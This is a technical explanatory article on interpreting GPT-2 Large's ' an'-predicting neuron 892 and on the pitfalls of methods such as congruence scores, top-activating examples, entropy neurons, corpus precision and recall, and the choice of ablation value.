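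The authors replied that the length of a neuron's output vector matters to the prediction. If two neurons' output vectors both point exactly towards " an", each has a cosine similarity of 1 with it, but if one vector is 100 times as long, it has 100 times the effect on the logit. Neo added that the model itself uses the dot product to turn the residual stream into logits.

That is true for equal activations, but the commenter's point was that activations need not be equal. ReLU is a simpler activation function that returns positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a ReLU neuron's input weights and constant are multiplied by 10 and its output vector is divided by 10, its activations become 10 times as large and its contributions to the residual stream stay the same. Its congruence with every token falls to a tenth, so congruence for a ReLU neuron partly reflects the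 arbitrary scale of its weights.

As the commenter also pointed out, GPT-2 uses GELU, which doesn't scale in this way. If the weighted input is 1, GELU returns 0.84. After the rescaling, the input is 10, GELU returns almost exactly 10, and dividing by 10 gives 1, so the contribution has grown by 19 per cent. The difference shrinks quickly as the input grows, to about 0.003 per cent at a weighted input of 4. GELU therefore fixes the scale of a neuron whose weighted input is mostly near zero, but hardly constrains the scale of one that is strongly active or off.

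Weight decay during training provides a second constraint. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it favours input and output vectors of equal length. Lengths of 2 and 8 give a penalty of 4 + 64 = 68, whereas lengths of 4 and 4 have the same product and give a penalty of only 32. The commenter noted that the model can get around this by scaling the inputs through the gains of the normalisation before the MLP, since weight decay probably doesn't apply to those gains. However, all the neurons in a layer share them, so changing the gains can't easily rescale one neuron relative to the others.

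Neo accepted part of the criticism and suggested multiplying the congruence by the average of the squared input weights. This would overcorrect, because in the ReLU example the squared input weights grow by a factor of 100 while the congruence falls by a factor of 10, so the score would rise tenfold. Multiplying by the length of the input vector instead would leave the score unchanged.

How much the dispute matters depends on what is being compared. When comparing the tokens that a single neuron promotes, the length of the neuron's output vector is irrelevant, because it multiplies every congruence by the same factor. The length of each token's vector does affect the logit, so the dot product is the better measure. Neither measure is enough to show which of several neurons matters most for " an", because a neuron's contribution also depends on how strongly it activates. A neuron with a congruence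 of 10 and a typical peak activation of 1 contributes less than one with a congruence of 2 and a peak of 8. Another reader of the post made the same point. The remedy is to record activations on real text.

### Where reading the output vector goes wrong

A neuron's output vector doesn't show when the neuron fires, so a neuron could have a very high congruence with " an" and never fire where an article should come next. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small and found that what a component contributes depends about equally on its weights and on when it fires. The output vector alone narrowed the answer to about a seventh of the vocabulary, or about 7,000 tokens. Neuron 892 is an unusually easy case because it has a handful of clear outliers.

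A neuron's output vector is harder to interpret in models with gated neurons, because their activations can be strongly negative, and a negative activation lowers the logits of the tokens that the vector appears to promote. Oskin found that nearly half the components carrying a prediction in such models had negative activations. This hardly matters in GPT-2, because GELU never returns less than about −0.17.

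Later layers can also remove what a neuron has written. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in a four-layer model, though with an attention head rather than a neuron. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote roughly the reverse of what one head in layer 0 had written, and together they removed about 91 per cent of it. Reading the early head's output through the unembedding was misleading. On a prompt about whether something was on the top or the bottom, the head seemed to favour " bottom" over " top". It seemed to favour " bottom" just as much when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text, so the apparent preference could not have come from the prompt.

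Only four layers follow layer 31 in GPT-2 Large, so there are fewer chances for this kind of erasure, but late layers do seem to do some of it. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. They found that neurons in the early-middle layers mostly strengthen a direction that they detect in the residual stream, while those in later layers tend more towards weakening it. Gurnee and colleagues also found many neurons at the very end of GPT-2 Medium that suppress particular groups of tokens. In the patching experiment on neuron 892, the 50 per cent recovery already includes the response of layers 32 to 35, so those layers can't have cancelled all of the neuron's effect on that pair of prompts.

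Some tokens score highly for many neurons. When Miller and Neo listed the most congruent neuron for each token, they found a group of odd tokens with very high scores, which they called "forbidden tokens". At first these all seemed to belong to one "forbidden neuron", layer 35 neuron 3354, but they also ranked near the top for many other neurons. Miller and Neo tentatively attribute this to hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be among the nearest neighbours of a large share of the others.

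Others have had to exclude similar tokens. McCormick (2025) compared all of GPT-2's input and output neurons with the vocabulary and found that the closest matches were often all very frequent or very rare tokens, which he filtered out. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents a method that splits a neuron's weights into several more readable directions. The method has to mask "glitch tokens", whose embeddings received too little training and have extreme lengths, because it otherwise keeps converging on them. A very long token vector produces a large dot product with any output vector that points even slightly towards it.

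Such tokens can also distort the second search. A forbidden token can be the best match for many neurons, but at most one of those neurons can be the token's own best match. The third step discards the others, even if the second word on a neuron's list is an ordinary one that would have been a clean match. If a forbidden token comes second, it lowers the neuron's score instead. It would therefore make sense to remove these tokens before the search and to subtract the average token vector.

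Both searches look for one outstanding neuron, so they miss words that depend on many weak neurons. Ten neurons that each add 0.3 to a logit have the same total effect as one that adds 3, but none of the ten would stand out. The other neurons with fairly high congruence for " an" may work this way, and Miller and Neo suggest the model might use them on prompts where it predicts " an" without much help from neuron 892. Attention heads can also raise a token's logit directly, as the name-copying heads in the IOI task do, and a search through the MLP neurons would miss them.

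### Entropy neurons

All of these readings treat σ as a fixed number, although every component's output helps to determine it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They estimated each head's effect on the correct token's logit with σ held fixed, then measured the true effect by subtracting the head's output before the final normalisation. On average, the two differed by 49 per cent of the true effect's size. A single neuron usually contributes much less than a head, so the error should usually be smaller. But a few neurons act mostly through σ, and they would seem to do almost nothing if judged by their congruences.

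Gurnee and colleagues found neuron 945 in layer 23 of a retrained copy of GPT-2 Medium while looking at neurons with large weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so they should persist only if they are useful. This neuron had the fifteenth-largest weights in the model, but its effects on the logits varied less from token to token than those of any other neuron, so its direct effect on the probabilities was tiny. It is also in the last layer, so no later layer can use its output.

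A neuron can also affect the logits through the final normalisation. If it adds a long vector in a direction that no token's vector points along, the dot products stay the same but σ grows, so the model divides every logit by a larger number. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and so probabilities of 87, 12 and 2 per cent. If the neuron doubles σ, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The order is the same, but the model is less confident. Because the probability is spread more evenly, the distribution has higher entropy, which is why Gurnee and colleagues call these entropy neurons.

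To test this, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising the activation of neuron 945 greatly increased σ and made the distribution much more even, but barely changed the rank of the correct next token. They also found that neuron 2882 in layer 22, whose output vector points almost the opposite way (a cosine similarity of −0.886), lowers σ and makes the model more confident. They were cautious about what these results meant for how the model normally operates, because they had forced the activations to chosen values and because, in some cases, a higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered the entropy.

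In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism at activations that occur on ordinary text. They replaced the activation of each of six entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small with its average over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then measured the change in the model's loss, its penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability, once with σ free to change and once with σ frozen. Freezing σ removed much of the change in loss for the entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons from the same layer.

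The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and a singular value decomposition shows how strongly each of 768 perpendicular input directions affects those logits. The effect drops sharply to nearly zero for about the last dozen directions. Stolfo and colleagues also found that entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions, so they can add length to the residual stream with hardly any direct effect on the logits. The same pattern appeared in other model families, including LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters.

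One of the six neurons, layer 11 neuron 2378, seems to hedge the model's predictions. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It strongly affects predictions on repeated text, where the model can copy the next token from the first occurrence and becomes very confident. When the researchers kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average during the repetition, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent.

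The same study describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These matter for the choice between articles because " a" is much more common than " an". A neuron that makes common tokens more likely would favour " a" whatever the next word sounds like. Measuring only its congruence with " a" would not show that it also favours thousands of other tokens.

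Baroni and colleagues tested entropy neurons further by removing the normalisation. They replaced the division by σ with division by a constant, one normalisation at a time, and retrained GPT-2 briefly to compensate. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing any of the three strongest entropy neurons with its average increased the loss. This effect disappeared in the version without normalisation, whereas retraining alone only weakened it. The model without normalisation was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 against 2.86. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of this increase in confidence.

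*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, in base models and the chat models made from them, and concluded that these neurons can't explain why the two often differ in confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) tested models on prompts that contradict what they learned in training. Replacing the activations of entropy neurons with their averages made the models switch between following the prompt and following their training more often than doing the same to random sets of neurons. Pure rescaling of the scores can't change which token ranks first, so if the models always gave their top-ranked answer, these neurons must also favour some tokens over others, at least when the scores are close.

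An entropy neuron could also mislead a patching experiment on " a" and " an". Suppose the logit difference is 1 on the apple prompt and −3 on the lemon prompt, and an entropy neuron is more active on the apple prompt. If patching its activation into the lemon run doubles σ, the difference shrinks from −3 to about −1.5. The relative recovery is then (−1.5 + 3) / (1 + 3), or 37.5 per cent, even though the neuron doesn't distinguish between the two articles. However, rescaling alone could never raise the logit for " an" above the logit for " a", and the neuron's congruence with " an" would be close to its congruence with every other token. Neuron 892 clearly promotes " an" over other tokens, which rules out this explanation of its 50 per cent recovery.

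## Checking the neuron against ordinary text

Neuron 892's output vector doesn't show when the neuron fires, and a single pair of prompts can't rule out that it responds to apples. A hand-picked pair can also make a finding look stronger than it is. Kramár and colleagues ran many of their experiments on single prompt pairs that they expected to involve clean circuitry. They warn that these may be best-case scenarios, because the change between the two prompts stays fairly confined to one circuit.

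In the judges' feedback on *We Discovered An Neuron*, Neel Nanda suggested plotting the neuron's activation over randomly chosen text. In *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo went further and ran the model on about 10 million tokens.

### The corpus test

The text came from the Pile, a large dataset that combines many smaller ones, including code, books and academic writing. Miller and Neo took a sample, split it into stretches of 1,024 tokens, and proceeded as follows:

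1. At every position, record the activation of neuron 892.
2. Record whether " an" has a higher logit than every other token at that position.
3. Sort the positions into bins by activation, each bin 0.2 wide.
4. For each bin, divide the number of positions where " an" came first by the number of positions in the bin.

The share of positions where " an" is the model's top prediction rises with the neuron's activation. It is close to 100 per cent above an activation of about 10 and reaches 100 per cent at the top of the range. Over the whole sample, the model put " an" first only about 1,500 times, or once in roughly 6,700 positions, so if the neuron were unrelated to " an", the share would be about 0.015 per cent in every bin. The result also makes it very unlikely that this is an apple neuron, which would often be strongly active where no article should come next.

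The rise is somewhat noisy. Miller and Neo suggest that other parts of the model also contribute to " an", or that other logits sometimes rise along with it. Small bins would add noise too. If " an" comes first at all ten positions in a bin, the true share could still be as low as 74 per cent, because that share would produce ten out of ten about one time in twenty.

The other spellings that neuron 892 promotes seem to add little noise, unlike " however" for the " though" neuron. Miller and Neo suggest this is because " An" and "An" are much rarer than " an", and the neuron promotes "an" less strongly.

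### 1,500 predictions, 12,000 occurrences

The token " an" occurred about 12,000 times in the sample, so even if all 1,500 of the model's top predictions were correct, they would cover only 12.5 per cent of those occurrences.

The two counts don't establish Miller and Neo's conclusion that GPT-2 Large systematically under-predicts " an". Suppose that at each of ten positions the model gives " the" a probability of 40 per cent and " an" 30 per cent, and that both are exactly right. Then " an" follows three times out of ten on average but is never the model's top prediction. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore rank a word first far less often than the word occurs. To test the conclusion, one would add up the probabilities the model gives " an" at all 10 million positions and compare the total with 12,000.

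The counts also describe the model as a whole, so they don't show how active neuron 892 was at the 10,500 or more occurrences of " an" that the model didn't rank first. The neuron may have been inactive, or it may have raised the probability of " an" from 5 per cent to 30 while " the" still ranked higher. Describing the neuron itself requires two rates. Its precision is the share of its firings at which " an" follows, and its recall is the share of all occurrences of " an" at which it fires. Miller and Neo's curve is closest to precision, though it counts the model's top prediction instead of the word that follows.

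An invented neuron, in a text of one million tokens, shows how far apart the two rates can be:

| Activation | Positions | " an" follows | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| 1 to 5 | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Below 1 | 999,500 | 902 | 0.09% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 0.12% |

With a threshold of 5, this neuron has a precision of 98 per cent but a recall of only 8 per cent, since it fires at 98 of the 1,200 places where " an" follows. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises the recall to 25 per cent but cuts the precision to 60 per cent. The neuron barely activates at the other three quarters of these places, so something else must be responsible when the model correctly predicts " an" there. A plot of the share in each bin would look much like the one for neuron 892, because it gives a bin of 100 positions the same width as a bin of 999,500.

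Accuracy, the share of all positions classified correctly, would be useless here because a rule that never predicts " an" is right 99.88 per cent of the time.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) later measured both precision and recall for a related behaviour in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They describe a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a newer open model, that promotes words starting with a vowel after the article " an". The full group passed their causal tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7 per cent of these ended in " an", a figure that corresponds to precision. For recall, they drew 8,000 prompts ending in " an" without checking whether the group was active on them. Removing the six neurons substantially changed most of the predictions, though not those for common expressions such as "to give you an", where "example" follows.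 The experiment concerns the word after " an", not the choice of the article, but the same design would work for neuron 892.

It would also help to test the choice between " a" and " an" separately from whether an indefinite article comes next. The corpus test counts a failure when the model ranks " the" above " an", although the neuron may still have favoured " an" over " a". One could take only the positions where the text continues with " a" or " an" and measure how well the neuron's activation distinguishes the two. This is closer to what the apple-and-lemon pair tested, and it would use all 12,000 occurrences of " an".

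### The trouble with top-activating examples

A quicker way to study a neuron is to read the passages that activate it most. Nanda's website Neuroscope lists the top 20 passages for each neuron in several models. For neuron 892, the strongest activations are on tokens just before " an", which agrees with the patching result.

Twenty passages are a tiny and extreme sample. For the invented neuron in the table, all of them would come from the top row, where the neuron is nearly always right. They would not show the 200 firings in the middle row that precede other words, or the 902 occurrences that the neuron misses. Miller and Neo therefore ran the corpus test to see whether the pattern held over a wider range of activations.

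An explanation can also score well on one measure and badly on another. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL with explanations written by GPT-4. All the explanations had scored at least 0.8, meaning that activations simulated by GPT-4 correlated closely with the real ones. The researchers then measured what share of the texts that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and what share of the activating texts fitted the explanation. They combined the two shares into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. The GPT-4 explanations averaged only 0.56 in the setting where randomly paired explanations scored 0.

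The choice of text also affects the measure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 17 ways of scoring explanations, using units in GPT-2 whose correct explanation was known. Plain correlation came first for both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, but it fell to fifteenth for both when the researchers calculated it on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. Accuracy came thirteenth for Small and fourteenth for XL. Correlation over the full range is therefore a good way to choose between explanations, but the F1 results show that a high correlation doesn't guarantee good precision and recall.

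### The interpretability illusion

In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described a further problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. They studied BERT, the model that fills in blanks, and found the sentences that most strongly activated the same neuron in several datasets. Each dataset showed a clear pattern, but the patterns differed. The top sentences concerned song lyrics in a set of trivia questions. On Wikipedia they described historical events or began with dates, and in books they described someone taking an object out of a container. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have reached a convincing but incomplete account of the neuron.

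Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to the fact that any common corpus covers only a small part of possible English. They recommend testing a hypothesis on several datasets. Merging the datasets is not enough. If a neuron's activation reaches 9 on lyrics, 7 on dates and 5 on containers, the top examples from a merged corpus with plenty of lyrics would all be lyrics, and the other two patterns would not appear.

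Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that some neurons are less exposed to this problem. Clement Neo, one of the two discoverers of neuron 892, and his colleagues studied what they call next-token neurons. Each has an output vector that points strongly towards one token, and its activity correlates with the prediction of that token. They expect these neurons to behave consistently across contexts, unlike the neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied.

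They also counted how many of the Pile's component datasets were represented among the top-activating prompts. They had 50 sets of prompts, each belonging to one neuron and one attention head that helps to activate it:

| Component datasets in the set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sets | 0 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each neuron's top 20 prompts, out of 10,000, came from more than one dataset, which makes it less likely that the patterns are peculiar to one kind of text. But 20 passages drawn at random from the Pile would also come from several of its datasets, so the number of datasets needs a baseline. If a random draw typically covered seven, a set covering three would suggest specialisation. Because the prompts were chosen from a merged corpus, counting datasets also can't reveal patterns that appear only at lower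 activations. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the strongest activations, and that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in certain contexts, such as natural language.

The argument from consistent behaviour is more convincing for a neuron's effect than for what activates it. Neuron 892 adds the same vector in a novel as in a computer program, so its direct effect is always to favour " an". But it could activate in different contexts in the two, including where no article makes sense.

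A neuron's output vector and its strongest activations can suggest different explanations. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) examined neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, a newer model than GPT-2, on about 20 million tokens. The neuron's output vector closely matches "again", so it looks like a next-token neuron. Its highest activations, up to 3.48, follow no obvious pattern. The strongest is on "door", before "often", and the next is on the end of "volcanoes", before "body". Its most negative activations, down to −5.12, usually come before other adverbs, such as "meanwhile" and "instead". The activations that do fit "again", for example on "once", never exceed 1.58, so a list of the strongest activations would have missed them.

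This happens because OLMo's neurons are gated. A gated neuron multiplies two inputs, so its activation can be positive when both inputs are positive or when both are negative, and in the OLMo neuron these two cases occur in different contexts. GPT-2's neurons have only one input sum, so neuron 892 can't have a second pattern of this kind. The example still shows that a clear output vector doesn't guarantee readable top examples.

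For neuron 892, the corpus test is better evidence against the illusion than the argument from next-token neurons. If " an" ranks first at 100 per cent of the positions in a bin, it does so in every component dataset represented there. The middle of the range is less certain, because a share of 50 per cent could mean 50 per cent in every dataset, or 100 per cent in news articles and none in code. A separate curve for each dataset would show which is true.

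### Replication

No published study appears to have replicated the result for neuron 892 on further prompt pairs or another corpus. Later studies, including those by Neo and colleagues and by Gerstner and Schütze, cite the finding without testing that neuron again. The Neuroscope examples are consistent with the result, but they cover only the neuron's highest activations. Miller and Neo published their code, and GPT-2 Large runs on an ordinary graphics card, so a replication would take little effort.

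### A procedure for checking a next-token neuron

1. Choose text that played no part in finding the neuron. Include text similar to the model's training data and several other kinds, and keep the sources separate.
2. Add some text that ordinary corpora lack. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests gibberish, glitch tokens and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. For " an", one could introduce an invented noun such as "ombrel" and check whether the neuron fires before its next appearance.
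3. At every position, record the neuron's activation, the probability and rank of the token, and the token that actually follows.
4. Cover the whole range of activations, including values near zero, and give the number of positions in each bin. Read a random selection of passages from every bin, not only the top one.
5. Fix a threshold on one part of the text, then report precision and recall on the rest, next to the token's overall frequency. Give both rates for each source separately.
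6. For a choice between two words, repeat the test on only those positions where one of the two follows.

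## Switching the neuron off or turning it up

The corpus test shows that neuron 892 is active where GPT-2 Large predicts " an", and patching shows that the neuron can move the model towards " an". Neither shows that the neuron is necessary for that prediction. Testing this requires removing the neuron's contribution on a prompt where the model already predicts " an". In practice, this means replacing its activation with another number, and the result can depend heavily on the number chosen.

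### What to put in the neuron's place

Let a(x) be the neuron's activation on prompt x. There are four common ways to replace it:

- Zero ablation: a(x) → 0
- Mean ablation: a(x) → ā, the neuron's average activation over some reference text
- Resampling ablation: a(x) → a(x′), its activation on another prompt x′
- Amplification: a(x) → k · a(x), with a multiplier k above 1

If the outputs of later layers and σ stay fixed, the logit difference changes by (new activation − old activation) × (w_out · d) / σ.

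Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation is 8 on the apple prompt and 2 on the lemon prompt. It averages 0.1 over ordinary text and 3 over positions where an indefinite article follows. Each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit difference, which is 3.5 on the apple prompt. The interventions then give these results on the apple prompt:

| Intervention | New activation | Logit difference | Preferred article |
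|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3.5 | " an" |
| Zero | 0 | −0.5 | " a" |
| Mean over ordinary text | 0.1 | −0.45 | " a" |
| Mean over article positions | 3 | 1 | " an" |
| Resampling from the lemon prompt | 2 | 0.5 | " an" |
| Doubling | 16 | 7.5 | " an" |

So two researchers could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model needs this neuron to write " an" without either making a mistake.

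Zero ablation shows what the model does without any contribution from the neuron. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and need not be neutral. In GPT-2, zero is close to the normal output of a neuron that is usually off, but a neuron that is active on every text is never near zero, so zeroing it puts the later layers in a state that never occurred in training. Even a neuron that looks inactive may still be contributing something. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* finds that some neurons actively use negative inputs, where GELU's output is small but not zero.

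Mean ablation tests whether the model needs the neuron's activation to vary with the text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The result depends on which text is used to compute the average. Averaging over ordinary text removes the information that a vowel sound is coming and any information that an article is due. Averaging over article positions keeps most of the information that an article is due.

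An average can also be a value that the neuron never takes. If its activation is 0 on half of the texts and 8 on the other half, the mean is 4. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) therefore proposed using the neuron's most common value, a method they call peak ablation, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They attribute the damage from ablation both to the loss of the information that the neuron carried and to the noise that an unusual replacement value adds.

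Pochinkov and colleagues replaced the values of a random half of the units inside the attention layers of Mistral 7B. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60 per cent to 51 per cent when they used peak values as replacements, 50 per cent when they used means and 48 per cent when they used zeros. It fell to between 18 and 27 per cent when they took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens or generated text. The ranking may be different for MLP neurons, because their activations are distributed differently. Optimal ablation is another method, which uses the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

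The poor result for resampling comes from using unrelated inputs. With a matched prompt, resampling is the same as patching in the reverse direction and tests whether the model needs the information that differs between the two prompts. Every replacement value is one the neuron really takes, but the combination can still be unnatural, since the rest of the model is processing "apple" while this neuron has its "lemon" value. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer matched prompts partly because they tend to keep the model closer to its normal states than zeros or means do.

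The choice of ablation method matters less for coarse comparisons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the neurons most important to each of several domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. With all three kinds of ablation, removing a domain's neurons harmed tasks in that domain more than removing other domains' neurons did.

### Turning the neuron up

Amplification tests whether increasing the neuron's activation makes the word more likely. The amplified activation, k · a(x), is outside the normal range once it exceeds any activation the neuron reaches on real text.

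A commenter on *We found an neuron in GPT-2* suggested that if the neuron's input weights were large enough, the model should predict the same token whatever the prompt. Miller replied that one could multiply neuron 892's input weights by 100. He said the corpus data suggest that " an" is almost always the top prediction once the activation exceeds 10, but that other activations might prevent this by raising other logits or by causing later neurons to suppress " an".

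Multiplying a neuron's input weights by a large number doesn't always increase its activation. If the weighted input is 0.5, multiplying it by 100 gives an activation of 50, but if it is −0.5, the result is −50 and GELU returns zero. The neuron would fire very strongly wherever it was already slightly active and stay off elsewhere. Multiplying the activation itself scales it by the same factor everywhere, but this hardly affects a neuron that is off. Turning the neuron on everywhere requires setting its activation to a fixed value.

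The corpus data also come from places where the neuron reached 10 without intervention, usually because " an" fit the context. Suppose an activation of 10 adds 5 to the logit of " an". In the middle of a word, " an" might trail the top token by 12, so forcing the neuron to 10 would not make " an" the top prediction. One could set the activation to 10 at random positions and compare how often " an" is the top prediction with the share in the corpus test. The difference would measure how much of that correlation depends on the rest of the model.

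### What is on record for neuron 892

Miller and Neo tried removing the neuron during the hackathon. In feedback on *We Discovered An Neuron*, one judge lists ablation and "weight modulation" among their steps. "Weight modulation" probably means scaling the neuron's weights, but the judge gives no multiplier or result.

Judging by Nanda's feedback, the ablation reversed the sign of the activation instead of setting it to zero. He called this a somewhat weird operation that might be more likely to break things, and recommended mean or random ablation. GELU can't return strongly negative values, so changing an activation of 8 to −8 creates a state that no text can produce. It also subtracts the neuron's contribution twice, which in the invented example would lower the logit difference from 3.5 to −4.5. Reversing any neuron that promotes " an" would lower the " an" logit, whether or not the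 model needs that neuron.

Nanda found the patching results more convincing than the rest of the work. The abstract of *We Discovered An Neuron* mentions only patching. The later post calls the neuron "crucial for predicting" the token " an", which suggests necessity, but it gives no figures for ablation or scaling and so does not report how much the logit of " an" falls when the neuron is ablated.

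Given the 50 per cent recovery, putting the neuron's lemon value into the apple run would move the logit difference roughly halfway to its value on the lemon prompt, if the neuron's effect were the same in both directions. The model would then still give " an" a higher logit than " a" if " an" leads by more on the apple prompt than " a" does on the lemon prompt.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, made a similar measurement on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as it judged whether statements were true or false. They found one neuron whose output vector promotes "true" and "yes" and works against "false". When they replaced the neuron's activation with its activation on the opposite version of each statement, the model's total margin for the right verdict fell by 52.7 per cent. On average, the model still favoured the right answer.

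### When zeroing misleads

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying any information about the question. In the first of two studies, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two options labelled A and B, and defined the margin as the correct letter's logit minus the other letter's.

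For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers by how much zeroing them lowered the margin. Zeroing all 12 at the last token of the prompt cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers left it unchanged. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost perfectly, and the ranking of all 4,095 possible subsets hardly changed when Yavuz reworded the questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same groups, without reselecting the neurons, still lowered the margin by 24 per cent.

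Yavuz then replaced the activations of the same 12 neurons with their values from other questions:

| Replacement value | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | −27% |
| Mean over other capital questions | 0% |
| Value from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Value from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |

Each neuron's activation was almost the same on every question. The median magnitude was 2.53, and the median deviation from a neuron's average on the other questions was 0.12. Zeroing the neurons therefore removed a nearly constant signal, and there was no sign that it contained information about Paris or even about which letter was correct.

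A constant vector can't directly favour the right letter on every question, since a push towards A would hurt whenever B is right. The vector probably works indirectly, by helping later layers or the final normalisation produce a larger margin for whichever answer the rest of the model supports. Because the vector is constant, the neurons act like a bias term, a fixed number that the model adds regardless of its input.

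The random-neuron control couldn't reveal this. Zeroing 12 random neurons doesn't lower the margin, which rules out general fragility. But most neurons have little effect on any given answer, so zeroing either a group that supports every answer in this format or one that stores the capital of France will lower the margin more than zeroing a random group. Drawing more random neurons doesn't help, because the problem is replacing activations with zero, and the control only changes which neurons are zeroed.

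The selection method made this outcome more likely. Yavuz first ranked the neurons by activation × gradient, an estimate of their effect that can be large even for a neuron whose activation never varies. Attribution patching instead multiplies the gradient by the difference in activation. For this neuron, the difference is 0.12 and the activation is 2.53, so its score would be about a twentieth as large.

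Ahmad and colleagues describe a scale that makes the mismatch visible. For two matched prompts, let m be the midpoint of the neuron's two activations and Δ the second activation minus the first. Replacing the first activation with a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The neuron's own value is a dose of 1, the midpoint is 0 and the other prompt's value is −1. For the invented " an" neuron, with activations of 8 and 2, setting it to zero is a dose of −1.67, somewhat beyond the lemon value of −1. For a neuron with activations of 2.65 and 2.41, which is typical of Yavuz's groups, setting it to zero is a dose of about −21. Mean ablation has a milder version of the same problem, because a small error in the midpoint becomes a large dose when the two activations are close together.

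Neuron 892 can't be a constant neuron of this kind, because patching it would then have recovered nothing. Yavuz's second study, on two-step reasoning questions, also found groups that were sensitive to having their values replaced with those from other questions.

### Self-repair

Removing a neuron can also make it seem less important than it is. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that when they removed the attention heads that copy the right name in the IOI task, other heads, which they called backup name movers, did much of the copying instead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads in GPT-2 Small changed the margin for the right name by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing them along with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

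McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might teach a model to cope with missing parts. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the compensation as about 70 per cent of the loss, and note that the remaining 30 per cent is usually enough to detect an important component.

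Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head that had been raising the logit sometimes increased the logit.

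Some of the effect comes from the final normalisation. Removing a component that agrees with the rest of the residual stream tends to shorten the stream, so σ shrinks and all the remaining contributions grow. If r is the old σ divided by the new one, and no other component responds, then

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and r is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, which is −0.21, so a 2 per cent change in σ hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in a small Pythia model on the tokens where it contributed most. They found that σ shrank in 91 per cent of cases with resampling, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. They recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

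This is less of a problem for the choice between " a" and " an", because the logit difference is usually much smaller than a single logit. If the original difference is 3 and the head adds 0.5, the same calculation gives 0.06 − 0.51 = −0.45, which is close to the true contribution.

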